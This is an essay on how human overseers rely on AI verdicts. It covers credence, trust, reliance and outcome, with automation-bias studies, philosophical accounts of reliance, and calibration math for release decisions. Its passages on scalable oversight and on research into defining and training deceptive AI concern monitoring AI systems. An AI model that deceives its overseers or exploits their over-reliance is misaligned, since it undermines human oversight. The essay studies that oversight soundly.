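# Relying on AI Judgements in Oversight: How Reliance Differs from Belief and How It Is Measured

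## What an overseer decides, and what can be measured

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene where risks call for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. On this understanding, an overseer is any person or body that decides whether to accept, correct, stop or release an AI's output or a whole AI system. Overseers increasingly have a second AI's judgement of the work when they decide. It then matters whether that judgement is right, what the overseers think of it, and what they do next.

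An engineer at a bank is deciding whether to approve a change to the payments software. An AI agent wrote the code, and a second AI system, the reviewer, returned the verdict "safe". She can approve the change so that it goes live tonight, or hold it and spend most of tomorrow reading the code herself.

Four facts about her situation are easily confused. Her *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that she assigns to this verdict being correct. Her *trust* is her general confidence in the reviewer. Her *reliance* consists of acting or planning on the supposition that the verdict is correct, which philosophers have argued she can do without believing it. The *outcome* is the gain or loss to the bank and its customers from her decision.

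Suppose the overseer's credence that the AI's verdict on a change is correct is 0.8. If the running software has a fault that loses payments every hour, and the change is meant to repair it, she may well approve it at once, because a day's wait is worse than a one in five chance of a bad change. If nothing were urgent, she would hold the change at the same credence. Now suppose her credence is 0.98, but an error would pay forty thousand salaries twice, so she reads the code before deciding. Both choices seem reasonable, even though she is more confident in the verdict she doesn't rely on, because the credence at which acting becomes worthwhile, her decision threshold, depends on the stakes.

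Trust and credence can also differ. The overseer may trust the reviewer as much as ever and still doubt this verdict, because the change touches an old library that the reviewer has handled badly before. Or she may learn that the vendor hid a serious fault last year and lose much of her confidence in the product, while her credence in today's verdict stays the same because the change is three lines long and she can see that it is right. Outcomes can differ even when her credence, trust and conduct are the same. She may approve two changes and have one of them break, which she should expect occasionally if her credence was 0.9 both times.

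Agreeing with an AI also differs from relying on it. If the engineer reads every line, finds the code sound and approves it, her approval agrees with the AI's verdict but does not depend on it. The bank's records would show the same approval if she had read nothing. She could also rely on the verdict only in part, by releasing the change to one customer in a hundred or by reading only the function that moves money.

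### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms predate language models and come from research on autopilots, alarms and control rooms. In their review of how people work with automated systems, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define *use*, a neutral term, as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to a failure to monitor or a biased decision. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set such alarms without considering how rare the danger is. If one change in a thousand is dangerous, and a detector wrongly flags one safe change in a hundred, it raises about ten false alarms for every dangerous change, and people learn to ignore it.

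Their fourth category, *abuse*, gets too little attention. It occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. Parasuraman and Riley held that it can promote both misuse and disuse. If the bank sends its engineer forty verdicts an hour, whoever set up the job is partly responsible for her careless approvals.

In their account, trust was one of several influences on use, alongside workload and risk. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) put trust at the centre. Researchers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky act itself. To resolve this, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the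 behaviour. In their much-repeated phrase, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves.

Lee and See considered real accidents and cases where people rejected automation, as well as laboratory work. When a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See attributed such failures partly to a mismatch between people's trust in a machine and its real capabilities, and they called a good match "calibration".

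Forecasters use "calibration" more strictly, to mean agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims to which they give 90% are true. A credence of 0.9 can be checked in this way, at least over many cases, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot, because it does not state a probability.

The same research tradition introduced the term *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described a test in which eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges.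 Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave a wrong directive six times.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they had heard, and correctly remembered afterwards, that the gauges were always accurate. They followed these directives even though they underestimated how often the aid was correct, putting the figure at about 82% when it was 94%.

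This does not quite show people acting against their beliefs. The joystick task needed constant attention, and a student who never glanced at the gauge had no reason to think this directive was wrong. It may be reasonable to follow a source one believes is right four times in five in order to keep watching something else. Students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Whether they over-relied on it in a way that should worry an employer depends on how much harm their errors would have caused, and errors in a simulation cause none.

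In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways to reduce errors of commission. Telling people that they must verify every directive did not reliably reduce these errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. Explaining automation bias beforehand helped, but participants who had this training still followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six.

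### How researchers measure each of the four

Some experiments collect all four kinds of data from the same people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those five again. The confidence ratings stand in for credence, a closing survey about the assistant for trust, the change of answer for reliance, and the correctness of the final answer for the outcome.

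Researchers measure credence by asking people to state it as a number. When Jones and colleagues first tried out their questions on 90 students, the students were right 47% of the time and reported an average confidence of 64.3%. In a well-calibrated group, those two figures would match. The gap should be interpreted cautiously, because the experimenters deliberately wrote questions that people tend to get wrong. It is also unclear whether people treat a confidence slider as a probability scale. The slider went down to zero, even though each question had two possible answers and anyone less than 50% confident in one should have picked the other.

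Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements about a system's competence or honesty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares scores on such a scale with how often people followed an AI's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which is the effect one would expect distrust to have. But *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students who were openly sceptical of AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, still relied on it heavily and made little use of human experts, whom they trusted. A plausible explanation is that they found AI socially easier to turn to, even though they rated it low as a source of knowledge.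 This evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it is better at explaining the pattern than at showing how common it is.

Reliance is hard to observe because a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer alone. Experimenters usually address this by asking for an answer, showing the AI's advice, and then asking again. If the person's first answer differs from the AI's, a switch to the AI's answer is good evidence that the advice caused the change. The *reliance level* is the share of these initial disagreements in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that objectively measured whether people's reliance on AI was appropriate. Of 729 search results from two databases, 22 papers met the review's criteria. Twenty of the 22 used this answer-advice-answer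 design, and 20 of the 22 had novices as participants.

This design makes everyone form an opinion before seeing the advice. It may therefore miss the most complete kind of reliance, where an engineer approves a change without reading it or forming an opinion. Records from real use involve no such interference, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a log of a conversation with an AI shows what the user said next and leaves her private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

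Most laboratory studies measure the outcome by the number of correct answers, which treats every error alike. For the bank, delaying a good change by a day and duplicating salary payments for a night are both errors, but the second costs thousands of times as much. Outside the laboratory, the consequences of an error are often unknowable. For example, a committee that blocks the release of an AI system never finds out what the release would have done.

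The choice of measure also affects what counts as *appropriate reliance*, meaning that people follow AI advice when they should and not otherwise. Many researchers say that a person over-relies whenever she accepts incorrect advice and under-relies whenever she rejects correct advice. By that definition, an engineer with excellent reasons for a credence of 0.98 over-relied if the advice she approved turned out to be wrong. Other definitions depend on what the evidence supported when she decided. The first kind is much easier to apply in an experiment, which may be why it is common, but it does not separate her judgement from luck.

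### When the overseer cannot check the work alone

The bank engineer could read the code if she spent a day on it, but for some work, reading the output is not enough to judge it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the strategy as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a second AI might assist the judge, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides for her to consider. These methods remain mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading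 AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

Any method of this kind raises the engineer's problem again, because the person who could not judge the work must now decide how much to rely on the help. One of AISI's open questions is whether people ignore the assistance or follow it slavishly, compared with what would be best given its accuracy.

Two other ideas on the same list concern belief. AISI asks whether developers could train better-behaved models by giving more weight to judgements that human raters are confident in, and less weight to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. These ideas are attractive because a well-calibrated overseer knows how often she is wrong when she feels 90% sure, and developers can check her calibration on questions with known answers before she judges anything important.

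But credence is only one factor in a decision to rely on an AI. Drawing on earlier models of such decisions, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, name three factors, which are how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and what she thinks is at stake. They add that the wish to save time or reduce work can also influence people, however much they trust the system. A calibration test assesses the probabilities but not the stakes or the wish to save effort, so overseers with well-calibrated beliefs could still make unsound decisions.

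## Thought experiments about relying without believing

Several philosophers think that relying on something involves more than acting on one's credence and what is at stake. It may involve nothing more. The engineer at the bank, for example, may simply decide based on a probability and some idea of how bad an error would be. The philosophers argue from imagined cases, mostly about ropes, shops and football rather than machines, in which a person seems to depend on something being so without believing that it is.

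Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) is an early source for the idea that a person can rely on something happening without believing that it will happen. Holton wrote that she does, however, need to "work around the supposition that it will". Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets this beside the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will do it. A sailor who plans to leave at half past eight relies on the tide in this sense.

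Holton also described a shopkeeper who discovers that her new employee was recently convicted of petty theft. It seems that she can decide to trust him with the till, although deciding this doesn't change her evidence about his honesty. Frost-Arnold (2014), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, lists reasons a person might have for such a choice. One is therapeutic, the hope that trusting someone will make him trustworthy. Another is coping, where trusting someone makes one's own planning simpler. An overseer can't expect to make an AI code reviewer trustworthy by trusting it with the payments software, but the second reason applies well to her. If she treats its verdicts on small changes as correct, she can plan her afternoon.

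The shopkeeper has a choice. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* contrasts her with people who have to depend on someone when they would rather not, and describes those people as merely relying. Many overseers are probably in that position. If the engineer's manager has left her no time to read code, her approvals are weak evidence of her attitude to the reviewer.

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguished belief from acceptance, which the shopkeeper's case does not separate. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or conclude in a particular setting, even if it does not feel true. People can adopt such a policy at will, but they can't choose to feel that something is true. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious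 Faith*, Alston adapts Cohen's distinction and remarks that if he tried to make himself believe, right away, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push".

Alston's own example is the captain of a defence in American football, who has to guess the other side's next play. From his experience of this quarterback, he thinks a run through the middle by the fullback is most likely. He doesn't feel sure of it, because nobody can predict exactly what a quarterback will do. But he accepts that the run is coming and lines up his players to meet it. Alston thinks there are limits to what the captain could have accepted. For example, he could not have accepted that the quarterback would take the ball and run the wrong way.

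Michael Bratman's *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) added that what a person accepts can change between settings while his beliefs stay the same. Someone planning a building project is unsure whether he can afford to do all of it at once. To simplify the planning, he takes it for granted that the costs will be at the top of the estimated range. If a friend offered him a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently, because the top of the range is not his best guess. An AI laboratory does something similar when it classifies a model as dangerous purely as a precaution.

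### Alonso's theory of reliance

Alonso's general theory of reliance, in *What is reliance?* (2014), treats it as a cognitive attitude, like belief and unlike desire. On this theory, reliance has the constitutive aim of guiding thought and action in a way that is sensible given the person's practical or theoretical ends. An aim is constitutive of an attitude if having that aim is part of what the attitude is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* compares this with concealing, since part of concealing an object is having the goal that someone will not find it. Philosophers commonly hold that belief aims at truth in this sense. If reliance aims at sensible guidance instead, that would explain why people take it up and drop it for practical reasons.

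Alonso's later paper, *Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020), develops the idea with the example of a climber who wants to get down a rock and wonders whether a piece of rope will hold her weight. If she relies on its holding, she will form the intention to climb down, think about which route to take and make certain moves, all on the premise that the rope will hold. She would do the same if she believed the rope would hold. The two attitudes differ in what makes them correct. The belief is correct if and only if the rope will hold, whereas relying on the rope is correct if and only if doing so guides her reasoning in a way that serves her ends.

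For the climber, these standards nearly coincide, because a rope that breaks will not get her down the rock. Alonso calls guidance of this kind "truth-directed". He contrasts the climber with a mathematician who assumes a proposition to derive a contradiction from it. The mathematician builds her proof on the assumption while thinking it is false, and it still serves her purpose. Overseers are nearly always in the climber's position. The bank, for example, gains nothing when an engineer acts on a wrong verdict.

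Alonso also gives necessary conditions for reliance to be reasonable, which is different from its being correct. The person must have a relevant end and good reasons to believe that relying on the proposition is a means to that end. Where the means works only if the proposition is true, she must also lack sufficient evidence that it is false. This last condition is much weaker than the one for reasonable belief. She needs sufficient evidence that the rope will hold to believe it reasonably, but to rely on it reasonably she only needs to lack sufficient evidence that it won't.

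The two questions match the two definitions of appropriate reliance. Researchers who judge an approval by its outcome apply Alonso's standard of correctness, and those who judge it by the evidence at the time apply his standard of reasonableness. Both standards are legitimate, but it would be a mistake to train people by blaming them for failing the standard of correctness.

In Alonso's clearest case of reliance without belief, he intends to spend a weekend in Chicago and would like to see the Bulls play on Saturday. Then he hears that airline workers are deciding whether to strike. His evidence now supports neither the belief that he will be in Chicago nor the belief that he won't. He can still plan his Saturday on the premise that he will be there, and buy a ticket for the game. *Intending, Settling, and Relying* (Alonso 2017) has a similar case about a tango party. Maria, who is indecisive,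 has promised only to think about his invitation. He has no belief about what she will decide, but he can still intend that they dance, relying on her to accept.

Two details of the theory are open to doubt. The first is the condition about evidence. If the climber is escaping a fire and has no other way down, she should obviously use the rope, even if she has strong evidence that it will snap. Yet the condition as stated makes it unreasonable for her to rely on it. Alonso has since suggested that a credence above zero may be enough. That permits her to use the rope, but it also makes it harder to say that she is relying on the rope to hold rather than taking a desperate chance.

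The other is Alonso's claim that a belief "gives way" to reliance as soon as the person begins to plan with it. Alston saw no point in accepting what one already firmly believes, because belief brings everything that acceptance would and more, so on his view acceptance matters mainly in doubtful cases. If Alonso is right, an overseer relies on an AI's verdict whenever she bases a decision on it, even if she has no doubt about it, and we should judge all such reliance by how well it serves her ends. Following Alonso is simpler for a study of oversight, since the bank cares about the same thing whether or not the overseer has doubts.

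### Is reliance an attitude or an action?

Not everyone agrees that reliance is a state of mind. Marušić, in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, begins by asking how trust could be a kind of reliance. Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's good will, and Holton described it as reliance from a "participant stance", roughly the stance we take towards people who could betray us and not merely disappoint us. But we rely on things for reasons that show relying on them is worthwhile, and we don't trust people for reasons of that kind. If someone offered the shopkeeper a thousand pounds to leave the employee with the till, she would have a good reason to leave him there but no reason to think him honest.

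Marušić answers by distinguishing reliance from trust. Reliance consists in action, while trust consists in belief held from the participant stance, so trust can be the grounds for reliance without being a form of it. On this view, when the shopkeeper decides to leave the employee in charge of the till, she is choosing an action, which is up to her. Whether she trusts him depends on what she believes about him, which she can't simply decide.

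The disagreement matters for measuring reliance, chiefly in the period before a decision takes effect. Suppose a change to the payments software will go live on Thursday. On Monday, the engineer has set aside no time to read it and intends to approve it on the strength of the AI's verdict. On Alonso's view, she already relies on the verdict, and an auditor could find this out on Monday by asking about her plans, before anything can go wrong. If reliance consists in action, she has not yet relied on the verdict, and the auditor has only grounds to predict that she will.

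In practice, plans lead to observable actions. If she has told the payroll team to expect the new version, or cancelled the colleague who was going to test it, she has already acted on the supposition that the verdict is correct. So the two views disagree only about plans she has not acted on at all. A definition that counts both acting and planning on a supposition covers all of these cases and lets researchers look for reliance early. Its weakness is that people abandon plans, so a survey of what overseers intend to do is less useful than a record of what they did.

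The other difficulty is unreflective dependence. Ferrario takes from Goldberg the idea that a person can rely on something without having any belief about it, or even being aware that they rely on it. Suppose the bank's software hides every change the AI reviewer rejects, and nobody has told the engineer. Whether good changes reach her then depends on the reviewer rejecting only bad ones. If this counts as relying on the reviewer, no questionnaire about her confidence could detect it. Nor could an experiment that asks for her answer before and after advice, because she never receives any.

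It seems strained, though, to say that the engineer acts on a supposition that has never played any part in her thinking. On Alonso's account, reliance is a disposition to reason from a premise, and while a person need not have the premise consciously in mind, she does have to use it in her reasoning. It would be more natural to say that the bank relies on the reviewer's rejections and that the engineer is exposed to the reviewer's errors. By contrast, the students in Skitka's flight simulator who followed a directive without glancing at the gauges had the directive in front of them, and they plausibly took its correctness for granted without ever asking themselves about it.

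### Could credence and stakes explain every case?

A decision theorist can explain each case without appealing to a further attitude. The football captain thinks a run through the middle is the most likely play, and lining up against it gives him the best expected result. The shopkeeper weighs some risk of theft against the benefits of a working employee. The traveller gives the trip to Chicago a middling probability and badly wants to see the game, so he buys a ticket. Alonso adds that the traveller might sensibly buy a refundable ticket and plan to cook at home if the trip falls through. This seems to weaken Alonso's argument, because we should expect such hedging from someone acting on a probability, while someone who really took it as a premise that he would be in Chicago would have no use for a refund.

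We already need credences and values to explain why people buy insurance or take umbrellas. If credences and values also explain the ticket case, we don't seem to need reliance to explain it.

Alonso discusses a version of this proposal in his paper on planning. If his credence that he will be in Chicago is only 0.2, he will, other things being equal, be readier to plan dinner at home. But he may value a game there so much more than the dinner that planning for the game is still worthwhile. He grants that a decision theory of this kind explains in detail when planning on a premise is worthwhile, but it does not identify the attitude he then reasons with. When he works out how to get to the stadium, he takes it as given that he is in Chicago, and having a credence of 0.2 that he will be there is not the same as taking it as given. So credence and stakes may lead him to adopt the premise, but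 the premise guides the rest of his planning.

He also objects that the proposal is too demanding, because people often lack the time, energy and intellectual resources to assign probabilities and values to everything. This objection is weaker, because many decision theorists use credences and values to describe patterns in what people choose, without supposing that anyone does the calculations.

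The first reply is better because it bears on what people will do. Suppose the engineer decided in January to treat the reviewer's verdicts on small changes as correct. In March she hears of a couple of bad verdicts in another department, and her credence falls far enough that checking would be worthwhile. If credence and stakes directly control what she does, she should start checking. If she adopted a premise in January, she may well carry on without checking until something makes her reopen the question. The decision theorist can answer that reopening it takes effort, and that the theory predicts she will carry on once that effort is counted. That may be so, but the theorist then has to treat the question as closed in the meantime, which is more or less what Alonso and Bratman meant by a premise.

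The refundable ticket is less of a problem than it seems, because people can rely on a premise for one purpose and not for another. When the traveller decides how to spend Saturday, he assumes that he will be in Chicago, but he doesn't assume it when he decides what kind of ticket to buy. Frost-Arnold also argues that it can be rational to make back-up plans. In that account, trusting someone to do something means taking it as a premise that they will do it, whether by believing it or by accepting it.

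Some of these cases hold up better than others. The captain's is the easiest to explain away, because the premise he accepts is also the outcome he thinks most likely, and he bases only a single choice of formation on it. The mathematician is confident that her assumption is false, so her credence in it can't explain why she reasons from it. Her confidence in the method of proof can, and she doesn't act as if the assumption were true outside the proof. Her case shows that supposing differs from believing, but it isn't much help in understanding someone who releases software.

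Bratman's builder is harder to explain by credence and stakes alone. A decision theorist can say why his caution makes sense, because running out of money with the roof half built is worse than building in two stages. But the figure he plans with is not his best estimate of the cost, so even an interviewer who measured his credences perfectly would still have to ask what figure he was assuming. Groups can also rely on a premise in a way that their members' credences don't reveal. Five members of a release committee might have credences anywhere from 0.7 to 0.99 that a safety test is valid, and agree to proceed on the basis that it is. The lawyers and engineers who then plan around that decision are working from the committee's premise. Credence and stakes may explain each member's vote, but there is no single credence to which the premise can be reduced.

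### If belief is itself a disposition to act

Other critics would accept that people reason from premises but deny that this differs from believing them. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He tips generously and argues the point with his uncle, but he also defers to well-dressed people without thinking and comes across as condescending when he tries to be nice to the man clearing tables at a diner. On what Schwitzgebel calls the intellectualist view, Daniel's sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for him to believe what he says. Schwitzgebel prefers a pragmatic view, on which belief depends on how a person acts and reacts in general. Daniel acts and reacts as a believer would in some ways but not in others, so he is somewhere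 between believing and not believing.

Schwitzgebel counts Cohen among the intellectualists because Cohen defined belief by what a person feels to be true, whether or not she is willing to act on it. If that definition is wrong, Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance is also in doubt. Alston's list of the marks of belief includes using the proposition as a premise and acting as would be appropriate if it were true, which is what reliance was supposed to consist in.

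The objection is strongest when applied to a real overseer. Suppose the engineer says she doesn't believe anything the AI reviewer tells her, yet she approves whatever it approves, plans her week around its verdicts and is astonished whenever one is wrong. It is simpler to say that she believes the verdicts and doesn't like to admit it than that she relies on them without believing them. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, who were openly sceptical of AI but used it heavily, may be in the same position. If so, the apparent gap between belief and reliance may only be a gap between what people say and what they believe.

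In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder propose, more precisely, that belief involves a disposition to treat a proposition as true in one's reasoning, and that high stakes can override this disposition. Their account explains how the engineer with a credence of 0.98 can believe that the code is safe and still read it because forty thousand salaries depend on it. She would ordinarily treat the code as safe, and only the salaries stop her from doing so. Alonso notes that their account fills a gap in the decision-theoretic proposal by making belief the attitude that people plan with. He himself thinks that practical considerations of this sort belong mainly to reliance.

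But a disposition to act shows in many ways, so one action is weak evidence of it. Someone who believes he will be in Chicago on Saturday would be surprised to be at home, would tell his mother he would be away and would see no point in a refundable ticket. None of this is true of the traveller who has heard about the strike. He plans for the game as a believer would, but otherwise behaves like a man in doubt. Even by Schwitzgebel's standard he falls well short of belief. So on the pragmatic view this is still a case of relying without believing. That view also arguably gives us a better test for it than Cohen did, because we can look at what else the person does instead of asking what he feels.

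Alston held that acceptance carries nearly all the tendencies of belief, including the tendency to be surprised if the proposition proves false, and lacks only the feeling that it is true. This doesn't fit his own example, because a captain who thinks that nobody can predict exactly what a quarterback will do should not be much surprised by a pass.

Bratman's builder also relies on the high figure without believing it, since he treats it as true in his budget but not when he bets. Habitual reliance is not a good example of relying without believing. An overseer may begin by treating an AI's verdicts as correct for one deliberate purpose while still doubting them. If after a year she has stopped looking for errors or expecting any, little distinguishes her from someone who believes the verdicts, and there may be no fact about when she began to believe them. A researcher who wants to show that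 people rely on an AI without believing it should therefore look for decisions with a definite purpose and limit, and check whether the person's doubts affect anything else she does.

### The same dispute in writing about AI

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, because trust requires a partner with motives or obligations. Ferrario thinks the debate has produced little agreement in philosophy and little consistent evidence in experiments, and proposes starting from reliance instead. When people rely on an AI, they should expect their reliance to be appropriate, efficient, and caused by the system's objective properties.

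In a tradition that Ferrario takes up, trust is the opposite of monitoring and measures how efficient reliance is, so a person who relies on a system and checks it less trusts it more. If two engineers approve the same changes based on the reviewer's verdicts, and one inspects every tenth change while the other inspects every second, the first trusts the reviewer more. On this account, all reliance involves some trust. Reliance therefore comes before trust, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance, and Marušić treats it as a belief that can be the grounds for relying.

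The proposal makes trust much easier to measure, since inspection rates are on record and no questionnaire is needed. However, people also stop monitoring because they are tired or because their manager has given them forty verdicts an hour, so a low inspection rate doesn't necessarily mean that the bank's engineers trust the reviewer. Under Ferrario's account, such reliance would fail the third expectation, since the engineers' workload would be causing it rather than the reviewer's reliability. But applying that expectation requires finding out why the engineers stopped checking, which the inspection records won't show.

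In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor may have good grounds to believe the result of a reliable medical AI and still not be justified in acting on it. If a reliable system finds a slow-growing tumour in a man of ninety, his doctor can be sure of the finding and still have good reason not to operate. Someone who saw only that she didn't operate might conclude that she doubted the AI. This is the reverse of the traveller's case, and it can be explained without a special theory of reliance, because a decision to treat depends on much besides the diagnosis.

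Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) count acting on an AI's output towards believing it. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, they define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise one's beliefs. They set three conditions: the person's commitment to a proposition must arise from the AI's output; she must then endorse the proposition, reason with it or act on it; and her reasoning and conduct must stay in line with the output over time. The third condition is meant to separate belief offloading from "one-off reliance or situational deference". In their example, someone new to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and goes to Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, as it suggests. He keeps going, and eventually he and others come to see him as rather posh.

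The first visit is plainly reliance and requires no belief except that the suggestion is worth a try. It is less clear that repetition turns it into belief, since he may go back because he knows where to get bread. An engineer whose policy is to approve low-risk changes on an AI's verdict will also act in line with its output for months, while remaining as doubtful as when she began. She would meet the second and third conditions, but whether she met the first would depend on whether she was committed to the truth of the verdicts, which is what we wanted to find out. Guingrich and colleagues also weaken the third condition, persistence, by allowing that earlier stages may already count as belief offloading under the first two. Without the persistence requirement, little in the definition excludes a single act of reliance.

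Deceiving someone usually means causing a false belief, and an AI system can't be relied on to report its own beliefs, so researchers on deception have a reason to define belief by behaviour. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that includes a behavioural test of belief. They treat belief as acceptance, and a system accepts a proposition if it acts as though it were certain that the proposition is true. The test applies only where the system would act differently if it learned that the proposition was false.

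We can apply the same test to people. The engineer who approves an urgent repair at a credence of 0.8 does what she would have done if she had known that the AI's verdict was correct, and she would have held the change if she had known that it was wrong. By this test she accepts the verdict, even though she thinks it has a one in five chance of being wrong. The test is therefore a poor measure of what she believes but quite a good measure of whether she relies on the verdict. However, it misses partial reliance. If she releases the change to one customer in a hundred, she does neither what she would do if she were certain that the verdict was right nor what she would do if she were certain that it was wrong, so by this test she does not accept it at all.

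## What a calibration score says about a release decision

On the decision theorist's view, an overseer's credence and the stakes determine what she should do. Researchers might therefore hope to assess overseers by their credences, which are easy to collect and score. An invented case shows how much these scores reveal about overseers' decisions.

Suppose an AI reviewer has called 100 outputs safe, and 95 of them are. An overseer decides whether to release or hold each output. Releasing a safe output gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses 99, and holding gives 0.

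If her credence that an output is safe is p, releasing it has an expected payoff of p × 1 − (1 − p) × 99, or 100p − 99, which is positive only when p is above 0.99. In general, if a correct release gains G and a wrong one loses L, the decision threshold is L/(L + G), which depends only on the ratio of L to G. When holding a good change also causes losses, as it did for the bank with a fault in its running software, a correct release avoids those losses, so G is larger and the threshold is lower.

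Ruth has a credence of 0.95 that each output is safe. She is perfectly calibrated, because 95% of the outputs are safe. Her Brier score, the mean squared difference between her credences and the outcomes (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. If she releases everything, her payoff is 95 − 5 × 99 = −400. If she holds everything, it is 0. Her credences and the outcomes are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can show which she did.

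Under the threshold rule she should hold everything, but she might easily release everything because 95% sounds safe. Judging her by the share of correct decisions would encourage this, since releasing everything is right 95 times in 100 and holding everything is right only five times. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this share is a sound measure only when both kinds of error are equally bad, which means a threshold of 0.5. This measure is still popular: when Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, they found that more than half the papers at two of the conferences used it.

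### Why a better score can go with a worse decision

Two more overseers, Omar and Lena, judge the same 100 outputs. Omar has a credence of 0.995 in every output and Lena has a credence of 0.8. His Brier score is 0.0495 and hers is 0.07, so his is better. Both release an output only if their credence is above 0.99, so Omar releases everything and loses 400, while Lena holds everything and loses nothing.

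Omar also scores better than Lena on the most common measure of calibration, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group cases by the probability that the person stated, find the gap between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ruth's ECE is 0, Omar's is 0.045 and Lena's is 0.15. Lena's credences are much further from the actual frequencies than Omar's, but they are wrong in a direction that does no harm here.

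*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a milder example. A forecaster says the chance of rain is 40% on half the days and 60% on the others, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what she does on any day.

Treating the Brier score as a sum of losses from many decisions helps explain why it favours Omar. Statisticians usually trace this idea to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), although Flores and colleagues credit the result for the Brier score to a 1966 paper. Schervish's method covers all simple choices between two actions and all *proper scoring rules*, which give a person the best expected score when she states the probability she really holds.

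Suppose the overseers face a release decision at every threshold c between 0 and 1, and each releases an output whenever their credence is above c. At threshold c, a wrong release has a loss of c and a wrong hold has a loss of 1 − c. When c is 0.99, the loss from a wrong release is 99 times the loss from a wrong hold, as in the example.

Suppose an overseer has credence p that an output is safe and releases it if p is above a threshold c. If the output is unsafe, she wrongly releases it at every threshold below p, and her total loss is the integral of c from 0 to p, which is p²/2. If the output is safe, she wrongly holds it at every threshold above p, and her total loss is the integral of 1 − c from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2. Doubling these losses gives p² and (1 − p)², which are the values of the Brier score (p − y)² when y is 0 for an unsafe output and 1 for a safe one. The Brier score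 is therefore twice the average decision loss, with every threshold counting equally.

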